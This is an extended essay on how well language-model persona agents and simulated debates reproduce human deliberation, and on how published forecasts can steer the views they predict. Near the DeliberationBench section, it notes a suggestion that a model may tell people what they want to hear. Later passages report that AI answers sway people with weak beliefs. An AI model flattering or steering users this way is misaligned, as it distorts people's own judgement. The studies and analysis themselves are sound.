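Someone who accepts constitutive construction can agree with all of this. Her objection is that nobody holds the predicted preference yet. She can grant that the forecaster knows what Ana would conclude and still insist that the authority may not report that Ana, or the valley, opposes the dam. It could report that nine in ten of the balanced processes it considered would end with a majority against the dam, and that the residents haven't yet been through any of them.

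## How well language models reproduce the results of human deliberation

Instead of holding meetings with residents, a water authority could now ask a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, to predict what they would decide. It could ask how one resident, Ana, would vote on a proposal she hasn't read, given her votes on forty others. It could ask what she would conclude after three weekends of reading and debate. Or it could ask the model to simulate those weekends, with simulated residents who change their minds for the same reasons real ones would.

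Success at predicting a panel's vote, identifying its arguments, or producing a lifelike transcript doesn't imply success at the others. Someone who knows only that panels on similar questions rarely changed their views much could predict a vote well without being able to name any of the arguments. A lifelike transcript can also end in the wrong vote.

### Filling in votes that people never cast

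Online platforms such as Polis and Remesh let thousands of people submit short proposals and vote on each other's. Nobody can read them all, so most people vote on only a few. Preference inference predicts how each person would have voted on the rest. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) cites a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for Remesh's method.

A program that predicts most individual votes correctly can still get the majority wrong, depending on where its errors fall. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support mending the pipes, and two programs each predict 80 of the 100 votes correctly. One misclassifies ten supporters as opponents and ten opponents as supporters, so it still predicts 60% support. The other misclassifies twenty supporters as opponents, so it predicts only 40%.

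*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 real consultations for this kind of distortion. Four were new, with about a million votes from nearly 90,000 people. The researchers hid some votes, had several kinds of program predict them, and checked both the individual predictions and the overall results. The most accurate program ranked only fifth at keeping each proposal's approval rate within a plausible range, and accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in that measure. Even the program that best preserved different groups' approval rates had an average error of about 22 percentage points for the group it got most wrong on each proposal.

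These tests are demanding, because the figure for the worst group is bound to be large and the plausible range is calculated on the assumption that people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. If mostly cyclists vote on a cycle lane, a program that correctly predicts everyone else's opposition will fail the test. But the main finding doesn't depend on how strict the standard is, because programs with similar accuracy differed in how much they distorted the result. Inferring votes is also the easiest of the authority's three requests, since the programs have people's real votes to use and nobody has to change their mind. Lequeu and colleagues still say that inferred votes can't substitute for participation.

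### Personas with no votes to go on

A forecaster often has no votes from Ana, only facts such as her age and job. *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) favourably summarises research on persona agents, language models told to answer as a described person would. According to the paper, agents with suitable backstories can approximate the spread of opinion in particular subgroups.

Jang and colleagues got much worse results when they put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas and compared the answers with national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, their main model, the share favouring a position was off by 29 percentage points in the average demographic group. Where the surveys showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons. The personas were also too alike. On the surveys' original questions, two personas of the same sex, age,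 education and region gave the same first and second choices nearly half the time, while two survey respondents who matched in these ways did so at most 8% of the time. Adding a life story to these basic facts didn't reduce the error.

### Rerunning the Shin-Kori poll

The Korean panel on the Shin-Kori reactors allows a closer comparison, because the committee released individual answers from its first survey. Jang and colleagues selected 498 of these respondents to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion. They built an agent for each respondent from age, sex, province, occupation and party, but left out the respondent's opinion of the reactors. They ran all 498 agents on each of six models.

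The agents chose between resuming and halting construction, read a short summary of each side's case, and chose again. They then debated in 83 groups of six for three rounds, each speaking once per round. In a separate "sealed monologue" run, the agents went through the same stages but each saw only its own earlier remarks. The table shows the percentage of agents that favored resuming, among those that chose a side.

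| | At the start | After the summaries | After the debate | After the monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

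Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of the agents initially favoured resuming construction, and only Claude-Haiku-5.5 started close enough to the panel for chance to explain the difference. All six models ended with a majority for halting, whereas the real panel voted to finish the reactors. Using the panel's initial 57% as the forecast would have missed its final share by about two points, while the most accurate of the six simulated debates missed it by ten.

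Halfway through, after the summaries, GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash were both within about four points of the panel. But Qwen had fallen 28 points to get there, while the panel had risen two. Qwen then kept falling and ended up with the wrong result, so checking only the middle stage would have made it look more accurate than it was.

The agents did better at comparing groups. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models identified the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons. Information about people's party may have helped. Their estimates of support within each group were still off by an average of 10 to 32 points.

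### Agents that move without hearing each other

The final shares after the sealed monologue were within nine points of those after the debate, which suggests that most of the movement did not come from agents responding to each other's arguments. On the policy questions from the national surveys, isolated agents also ended up in nearly the same place on average as debating agents in five of the six models. Other agents had a small influence in individual groups.

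This alone doesn't make the agents unlike people. The balance of the Korean panel also barely changed during its three days of discussion, and most of the jurors' movement in the Bloomfield Track study came before their formal discussion. An experiment by Jang and colleagues is more revealing. They showed each agent a statement arguing against its position and changed only the label naming the statement's author. Between 10% and 57% of agents switched sides, depending on the model, when the label named another participant, compared with 81% to 93% when it named the agent itself. An agent that switches sides because the opposing argument is labeled as its own isn't weighing that argument in the way deliberation requires.

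In the other experiment, GPT-6-sol agents debated in groups that began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other, or evenly split. On six of seven policy questions, all three kinds of group ended close together. If groups of people converged like this, it would be striking evidence that their verdict already existed before they deliberated. But on five of the seven questions, the public's actual opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended, so the debates seem to have revealed the model's leaning instead.

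Telling the Shin-Kori agents how their real counterparts had first answered brought the final shares closer to the panel's, at between 43% and 54%. But the agents mostly took the side they were given. In every model, at least 88% of those whose own answer after the summaries had been different ended up on the assigned side. The improvement came from adding the result of the first poll, which was already a better forecast on its own.

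Because the case is famous, the models may also have read about its outcome. When the researchers asked them directly, all six correctly said that the panel had recommended resuming. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant called Garam. No model came more than two points closer to the real panel's final share, and three moved further away, so knowing the outcome doesn't explain the failure. The real name may even have helped, since initial support for resuming fell by 14 to 26 points in four of the models without it.

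### Personas at America in One Room

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) ran a similar test on the American voters who met in Texas in 2019. They gave five models up to 13 facts about each participant and asked them to answer as that person before and after reading balanced briefing materials. The clearest results concern five questions about the other party's supporters, such as whether they were thinking clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants' hostility fell by 0.21 points, while that of GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50. Hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points among the personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3, five to seven times the real change, and hardly changed among DeepSeek V3's. Predicting no change would have been at least as accurate as any of the five models.

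The comparison isn't quite fair, because the personas only read the briefing, while the participants also spent a long weekend talking to their opponents. Meeting their opponents, rather than reading the briefing, may have softened the participants' views. A real Republican who had only read the briefing might not have softened at all, so GPT-5.1 isn't necessarily wrong about the effect of reading.

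In another check, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, and hostility fell by 0.75 among the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles give nobody a reason to think better of the other party, yet they changed the personas' hostility more than three times as much as the deliberation weekend changed real people's.

### Good manners and small gains

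The Shin-Kori and Texas studies test whether models reach the same answers as people. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) instead examines whether discussion makes agents' policy rankings fit their opinions about the issue better, as measured by the Deliberative Reason Index. The study includes 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice without discussion, to show how much the scores would change anyway.

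The agents' discussions scored an average of 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, against 2.98 for a European deliberative poll. But when the researchers explicitly told the agents to follow deliberative norms, discussion raised the reasoning index by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.10 in the human assemblies. The 0.03 estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On Swiss health care and on begging in Uppsala, the index fell.

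The agents' survey answers also started out about a third as far apart as those of the human groups. During deliberation, people's answers moved slightly closer together, while the agents' moved slightly apart. The agents' low starting diversity is not very surprising, because all the agents in a group had the same instructions, which did not ask them to act as different people, and they usually ran on the same model.

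Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 discussions in which the agents had different personas, based on clusters of real participants' answers. The agents' diversity rose well above the human level, perhaps because personas built from five distinct clusters leave out the people in between. The reasoning index still didn't improve. Agreement among human participants grew more on policies than on the underlying considerations, whereas agreement among the agents grew only on the considerations.

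He concludes that simulated democratic deliberation differs from the real thing "not in fidelity but in kind". A pilot with three topics and two models can't support such a strong claim, but it does show that making agents more different from each other isn't enough to make them deliberate like people. The high scores for politeness also call for caution, because Jang and colleagues found that groups in which no agent changed its mind scored as well as livelier groups on most measures of discussion quality.

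### When real people talk to a model

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) asked a different question and got more encouraging results. They studied changes in real people's opinions by having 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, for ten minutes on average. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants talked about travel. The rest discussed one of 12 topics, covering 65 proposals that four earlier deliberative polls had put to other people.

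Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This held for both American politics and rules about chatbots, and an association this strong would rarely arise by chance. It didn't appear among people who had talked about travel, so it probably came from discussing the topic.

But the conversations didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. In the original polls, the average gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations, it was 0.03 points larger, effectively no change. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a model may tell people what they want to hear more often than a political opponent would, but they didn't test this.

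*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that other people are important to deliberation. Some participants reflected on the issue with an AI's guidance before a group discussion. The discussion narrowed the gap in opinion between the groups' most extreme members in every condition, and narrowed it most among those who had reflected with the AI. The guided reflection made some of the opinion change happen earlier but didn't alter its overall direction.

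An authority could use this kind of result by paying a few hundred residents to discuss the reservoir with a model for ten minutes. It might learn which proposals would gain support over three weekends of deliberation, though it would probably overestimate how divided residents would remain. Because the residents would have thought about the question, however briefly, this method is closer to a short deliberation than to extrapolation.

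### What the failures leave open

These studies tested particular models under particular conditions. Jang and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models they tested, several of which were small. The Texas study and Flechtner's used models that are no longer the newest. More capable models may do better, but progress on other tasks doesn't guarantee it. On the survey questions, GPT-6-sol was no closer to Korean opinion than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

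The personas also contained little detail. A record of Ana's age, job and party would not reveal her evening walks by the river. The life stories that did not improve the survey answers were about invented people, so they don't show what a long interview with the real Ana would add.

The simulated discussions were also short. The Shin-Kori agents read about 340 characters in favour of each side, while the panel members had a month of study and three days of meetings. An agent that correctly predicts the effect of a short summary could still be wrong about the effect of this longer process.

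None of these simulations used a model trained on how opinions shifted in earlier panels. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab alone has run more than 150 deliberative polls, and a statistician might predict the next one from that record without simulating anyone. The failures are good evidence against replacing a panel with today's persona agents, but poor evidence that a panel's verdict is unpredictable. Using the first poll's result as the forecast would have worked for Shin-Kori, though not for Texas. A forecaster needs a way to tell such cases apart in advance.

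### A dilemma for a perfect simulation

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one chosen voter and then decides who will govern. Suppose the water authority had a machine that predicted the residents' verdict as reliably as Multivac is supposed to predict elections.

The machine might calculate the verdict from facts about the residents, without working out what they would say to each other. A critic could object that this may miss whatever deliberation creates, such as the water-sharing plan that came out of a lunch. Or the machine might simulate everything, including the lunch. The critic could then object that it had carried out the deliberation after all, with simulated residents in place of the real ones.

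The objection to shortcuts is weaker than it seems. A shortcut leaves out most of what happens in a deliberation, but that matters only if the verdict depends on what is left out. For example, a chess fan who knows two players' ratings can often predict who will win without foreseeing a single move.

If residents deciding between a reservoir and pipes would end up choosing a water-sharing plan, a model that compares only the first two options will predict the wrong choice. The local authority could look for missing options first. Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and the researchers suggest using such debates to bring out arguments for people to consider. They had no data to test whether real people would make these arguments. For some close questions, the only way to find the answer may be to go through the steps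 of deliberation.

It isn't obvious that the remaining case, a full simulation of deliberation, is itself deliberation. Some simulations do what they simulate, as when a simulated multiplication gives a real answer, but others don't, as when a simulated storm leaves the streets dry. If deliberating is only a matter of how reasons lead to a conclusion, the machine has deliberated. If it also requires something the machine lacks, such as caring about a river, the simulation is only a very detailed forecast. In that case nobody has deliberated, and the critic can only object that nobody holds the predicted view.

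If the machine has deliberated, the simulated Ana can give her reasons and answer objections, so she holds a considered view by the standard that the implanted verdict met. The real Ana still doesn't know what she thinks, so Lafont's objection to letting a mini-public decide for everyone else applies here too. If the simulated residents are detailed enough to care what happens to the valley, switching them off after the third weekend may also wrong them.

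The full simulation could be accurate even if the critic is right. The critic has shown that if the residents have to deliberate themselves, the simulation can't replace their deliberation. Whether they have to is a moral question that no simulation can settle.

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective will has no expression independent of the procedure used to find it, so people should use computed versions for guidance, not for binding decisions. This objection applies to both shortcuts and simulations. Even a perfect simulation of three weekends of deliberation would reflect one particular programme of speakers and papers.

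A language model could rerun the whole deliberation from the first morning with the same simulated residents, but with the farmer speaking last or with a different hydrologist, which no organiser can do with real people. If 970 of 1,000 balanced programmes ended with a majority against the reservoir, the authority would know far more about how much the result depends on the process than it could learn from any real panel. It would first have to establish that the simulated residents vary as real ones would, because the GPT-6-sol groups also reached the same position as each other, even when they had started from opposite sides.

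## How a forecast can replace or shape the view it forecasts

Suppose the water authority trusts its simulation, which predicts that 60% of residents would support the reservoir after three weekends of deliberation. If the authority keeps this forecast secret and doesn't act on it, the forecast affects nobody. But the authority wanted the forecast in order to use it, and both obvious uses can interfere with the views it describes.

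The authority might cancel the meetings because it thinks it already has the answer. This is called *displacement*, and it leaves no real result to compare with the forecast. In *steering*, the authority publishes the forecast and still holds the meetings, and residents might form their views around the published number. The forecast can then be compared with the result, but a close match may only reflect the forecast's influence.

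### When the forecast replaces the meetings

A forecast can replace only part of the deliberation. The authority might cut it from three weekends to one evening, or Ana might skip the hydrologist's talk because she has read how the vote will probably go.

An authority has most reason to cancel meetings when the forecast looks one-sided, and this distorts its record of past accuracy. Suppose it makes forecasts for 100 local questions and cancels the meetings on the 70 with lopsided forecasts. It holds meetings on the other 30, and the forecast matches the winning side in 18 of them. That 60% record covers only the close questions, where the forecast didn't replace a meeting. The other 70 forecasts may be much more accurate, since lopsided questions are easier to predict, or they may share an error, as all six models did on the Korean reactors.

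The authority could find out by holding the meetings anyway for a random tenth of the lopsided questions, but seven deliberations wouldn't settle much. A forecaster who is wrong a third of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting all seven right.

### Whether a public forecast can be right

Steering has a longer literature, which began with the opposite worry, that publishing a forecast can make it false. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the later debate back to him. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an epidemic, where a forecast of the disease's spread can lead to drastic public health measures that make the forecast look wrong in hindsight.

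Two papers answered Morgenstern's worry in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts and the other, *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the reasoning they share. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when R(P) = P.

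A graph can show that, if actual support varies without jumps as the forecast changes, some forecast of a vote share will come true even though forecasts affect how people vote. The curve plots actual support against forecast support, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Actual support can't be below 0%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. It can't be above 100%, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. The curve must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several variables.

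Without the condition about jumps, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose supporters rally when they read that they are losing and relax when they read that they are winning, so that 60% vote for the reservoir if the forecast is below 50%, and 40% do otherwise. Every forecast below 50% would be too low and every other forecast too high. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can handle even jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. Here, she could toss a coin between 49% and 51%. Her forecasts would be right on average, though each would be wrong by 11 points.

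A correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that on the 1954 approach the forecaster must know all of R, including how far people will believe her. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

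Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and savers in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, she can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one was possible. The outcome may not be determined until she announces her forecast.

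### Three forecasts that all come true

Suppose 10% of residents will support the reservoir whatever they read and 10% will oppose it. The other 80% are trackers. Each behaves as if she had asked three random neighbours and sided with the majority, except that she relies on the published forecast to tell her how likely each neighbour is to be in favour. If the forecast share is *p*, the chance that at least two of three neighbours are in favour is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The share of residents who end up supporting the reservoir is then

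0.1 + 0.8(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

Forecasts of about 15%, 50% and about 85% all come true. For 50%, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.8(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.5. A forecaster who knows the formula can publish any of the three and be right. If she wants the valley to reject the reservoir, or to embrace it, she can bring that about without publishing anything false.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula may do much the same by accident. Suppose she publishes a forecast of 60% and support turns out to be 62%. She updates her forecast to 62%, and support rises to 64%. If she keeps publishing the latest result, support reaches 82% after ten rounds, and each of her forecasts is off by less than three points. If she had started at 40%, support would have fallen to 18% in the same way. Small errors shrink near 15% and 85%, so those two forecasts are stable, but errors grow near 50%. An initial error of ten points,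 as in the most accurate simulated debate about the Korean reactors, could therefore decide which side wins.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. The paper calls predictions performative if they influence what they predict. For example, when a bank judges that a borrower is likely to default, it charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Programmers usually deal with such changes by retraining the model on the newest data, as the forecaster above did. The paper shows that repeated retraining converges if the model's influence is weak enough and some mathematical conditions hold. The result is a *performatively stable* model, one that makes the best predictions for the data that its own use produces.

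A stable model isn't always the best one. We can show this by adapting their example of a biased coin to the reservoir. Suppose 70% of city residents would support the reservoir if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast adds a fifth of a point of support for every point it is above 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it produces exactly 75% support. Suppose also that the authority scores its forecaster by the squared error for each resident, counting support as 1 and opposition as 0. The stable forecast has an average error of 0.188. An exaggerated forecast of 83% raises support to only 77%, yet its average error is lower, at 0.183, because residents are easier to predict when more of them are on the same side. A forecaster who wants the best score would therefore push residents towards agreement with one another, even if she didn't care whether the reservoir was built.

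So a forecast's later accuracy is poor evidence that the view existed before the forecast was made. Perdomo makes the general point that someone who sees only the forecasts and the outcomes could conclude that the forecaster is very good and has no influence. In the example with three correct forecasts, an observer who saw the 85% forecast come true would never learn that a 15% forecast would have come true as well. To find that out, the authority would have to show different forecasts, or none, to similar groups of residents.

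The three-way example works only if the forecast strongly influences residents, though. If only 60% of residents were trackers and the rest were divided evenly between firm supporters and firm opponents, only the 50% forecast would come true. Several forecasts can come true only if more than two thirds of residents follow the published number in this way. With weaker influence, as in the city example, a forecast shifts the result by a few points but doesn't determine which of two opposite verdicts residents reach. How strongly people follow a forecast of their views is an empirical question.

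### People who defended answers they never gave

Some of the closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers misled people about their own earlier answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current disputes in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

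The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over, the slip stuck to the back of the board and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted to. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

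People failed to notice about half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. According to three independent raters who didn't know which answers the trick had altered, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answers were at the ends of the scale, and those who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing them.

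These people learned about the trick the same day, so the study couldn't show whether the new views would last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before telling anyone. They recruited 150 people on a university campus and analysed the answers of 140. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy proposals from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, with two moved across the midpoint. Half of the participants only confirmed what they saw, while the other half also gave reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

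When people had accepted a false answer, their new rating was on the other side of the midpoint from their original one 73% of the time in the second survey and 41% a week later. For answers the tablet hadn't altered, the figures were 11% and 12%. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been less confident of the real one. Since the tablet altered answers at random, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the unaltered ones. By that comparison, altering an answer moved the rating by an average of about 13 points in the second survey and about 5 points a week later. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the results.

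The five-point shift was modest, but it lasted much longer than the shifts in the job-offer experiments. How long a shift lasts may also depend on what people are judging. Strandberg and colleagues mention that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a short-term change in preferences between faces but no effect a week later.

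The most worrying result for deliberation is that, among people who accepted a false answer, those who had argued for it shifted about 10 points further in the second survey than those who had only confirmed it. If Ana reads that she will oppose the reservoir and spends three weekends finding reasons why, the deliberation that should test the forecast might instead increase its influence on her. However, the experiments included nobody who argued back, as the family from the city would at a well-run meeting.

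False feedback also differs from a forecast in ways that could make its effect stronger or weaker. It could be stronger because participants believed they had given the answers themselves and the tablet showed what looked like proof, while Ana can dismiss a forecast as a computer's guess. It could be weaker because participants could remember their real answers, while Ana has never answered the question and has no memory that could contradict the forecast.

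### Predicted ratings and predicted choices

Online shops constantly predict people's tastes. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's own ratings. In the first two, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The predictions acted as anchors, as irrelevant numbers do when people judge prices. The effect was continuous and linear, so a prediction that was two stars too high pulled ratings roughly twice as far as one that was one star too high.

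These viewers had just seen the programme, so they had better evidence than any forecaster about whether they liked it. If a prediction can influence a rating even then, it could plausibly influence Ana's view of a reservoir nobody has built. But viewers lose nothing by rating a television show wrongly, and they may change the number they report without changing how much they enjoyed the show.

The closest recent study, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), concerns people's choices. Participants faced a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a person's reward depends partly on what a predictor has already guessed she will do. In one experiment, 201 people made the same choice five times, and after each round they learned what the AI had predicted, what they had chosen and what they had won. The AI never adjusted its predictions, but people's behaviour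 diverged depending on what it predicted, and this changed how accurate it was. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which even an arbitrary prediction can bring about its own outcome. The predictions influenced people even after they had repeatedly seen the AI get them wrong. But the prediction also affected how much people won, which gave them a reason to pay attention to it that Ana doesn't have.

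*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports another experiment, which looked at opinions but not at forecasts of them. People moved further towards an AI's stance when their initial belief was weak, and detailed answers that sounded neutral or confident were the most persuasive. That would make undecided residents the easiest to steer, and they are also the people a forecast of considered views is supposed to inform most.

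No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people an AI forecast of their own opinion on a public question and then tracked what they came to think. Existing experiments make it plausible that such a forecast would steer people's views, but none measures how strong the effect would be over three weekends of argument.

### Moderators, polls and the cost of waiting

No deliberation is free of outside influence, so a defender of forecasts can fairly ask why anyone should single them out. Somebody writes the briefing papers, chooses the experts and decides who speaks first, and each of those decisions may influence residents more than a forecast published on a website. A sealed forecast changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

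Telling Ana that the pipes leak is still different from telling her that she will oppose the reservoir. She can weigh the leak in making up her mind, and the farmer or the engineer can dispute it. The forecast tells her what she will conclude, and she can't examine the evidence behind it unless the forecaster provides that too. A single published forecast also reaches everyone at once, whereas the effects of thirty moderators with different habits may partly cancel out.

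Ordinary polls are a harder comparison, because they too report only a verdict. Besco (2016) found in a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. Those who often discussed their vote were especially sensitive to this, so discussion doesn't necessarily protect people from the influence of polls. Democracies tolerate this influence, and banning forecasts of considered views while newspapers print polls every week would be inconsistent. But residents can discount a poll by saying that most people haven't thought about the question. They can't discount a forecast of what people would conclude after careful thought in the same way, so it might carry more weight than it deserves.

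Forecasts can also push people away from the predicted result. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues distinguish the bandwagon effect, in which voters move towards the leading party, from the underdog effect, in which they move towards a trailing one. They link the first to mental shortcuts and the second to a concern for fairness. Underdog voters may limit how far a forecast shifts the total, but they don't restore the views people would have formed without it. If a resident opposes the reservoir because a computer predicted she would support it, the forecast has still shaped her view.

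More hopefully, an irritating or surprising forecast might make people think. Ana might read that she will oppose the reservoir, ask herself why, and remember her evening walks a week before the map would have reminded her. The study of AI-guided reflection gives this some support, since the guidance made some opinion change happen earlier. However, the AI in that study didn't tell people what they would conclude.

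Finally, waiting for deliberation can cost more than acting on a forecast. Suppose a delay would cost the region $2 million, the forecast has a 10% chance of favouring the wrong option, and choosing wrongly would cost $15 million. Acting on the forecast then has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. If the wrong choice meant needlessly flooding a valley, at a cost of $200 million, the expected cost would be $20 million and the authority should wait. This calculation favours waiting because it assumes that deliberation never goes wrong. It also leaves out any value in residents settling the question themselves, which Manin and Lafont would consider the main point. Still, it gives some reason to treat an emergency repair differently from a dam, because a city can undo a repair.

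### What each safeguard gives up

Sealing the forecast until residents have voted is the most reliable protection against steering. It also makes the forecasters' record a better measure of their accuracy, because a sealed forecast can't make itself come true. But the authority loses nearly everything else it wanted from the forecast, since it can't use a sealed number to plan the meetings or decide whether to hold them. Officials who can read the forecast could also still let it replace the residents' own views, so someone outside the authority would have to hold it.

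The authority could instead *show several forecasts with their reasons*. If simulated programmes of speakers lead to different results, residents would read that people like them might end up on either side, and why. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, built something similar for personal decisions. Participants named two options and talked to simulated older versions of themselves who had chosen each one. The system also offered a third future, based on an alternative they hadn't mentioned. Showing several forecasts makes it harder to treat any one as inevitable, but it doesn't give residents a clear answer. Whoever selects the forecasts can also influence the result, since people shown three options tend to prefer the middle one. And if detailed messages are more persuasive, adding reasons to a forecast may increase its influence, though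 residents can at least argue with the reasons.

A third approach is to *forecast the arguments and leave out the verdict*. The authority would publish the considerations residents are likely to raise, such as the leaking pipes, the dry summers and the orchards, without estimating how many people would find each one convincing. This preserves much of what a simulation does well and lets residents weigh the arguments themselves, but it omits the number that a planner in a hurry most wants. The order of the list could still matter, so the authority should vary it between residents, as the Korean committee did with its briefing books.

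The authority could also publish the forecast but *treat it as provisional*, promising to replace it with whatever residents conclude and to do nothing irreversible before then. This keeps most of the speed, because engineers can start drawing up plans. But calling the forecast provisional does little to stop it from steering residents' conclusions. Students' Social Security digits influenced what they would pay for wine, although they had every reason to know the digits were irrelevant. Contracts, budgets and jobs also come to depend on a provisional plan, so officials may find it increasingly hard to abandon.

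An authority that publishes any forecast could at least measure how much it sways residents by showing it to a randomly chosen half of them and having the two halves meet separately. With 150 residents in each half, the authority could reliably detect only a large effect. Chance alone would often produce a gap of five or six percentage points between the halves, and a larger one if residents in the same meeting influence each other. A smaller effect could go undetected and still decide a close vote.
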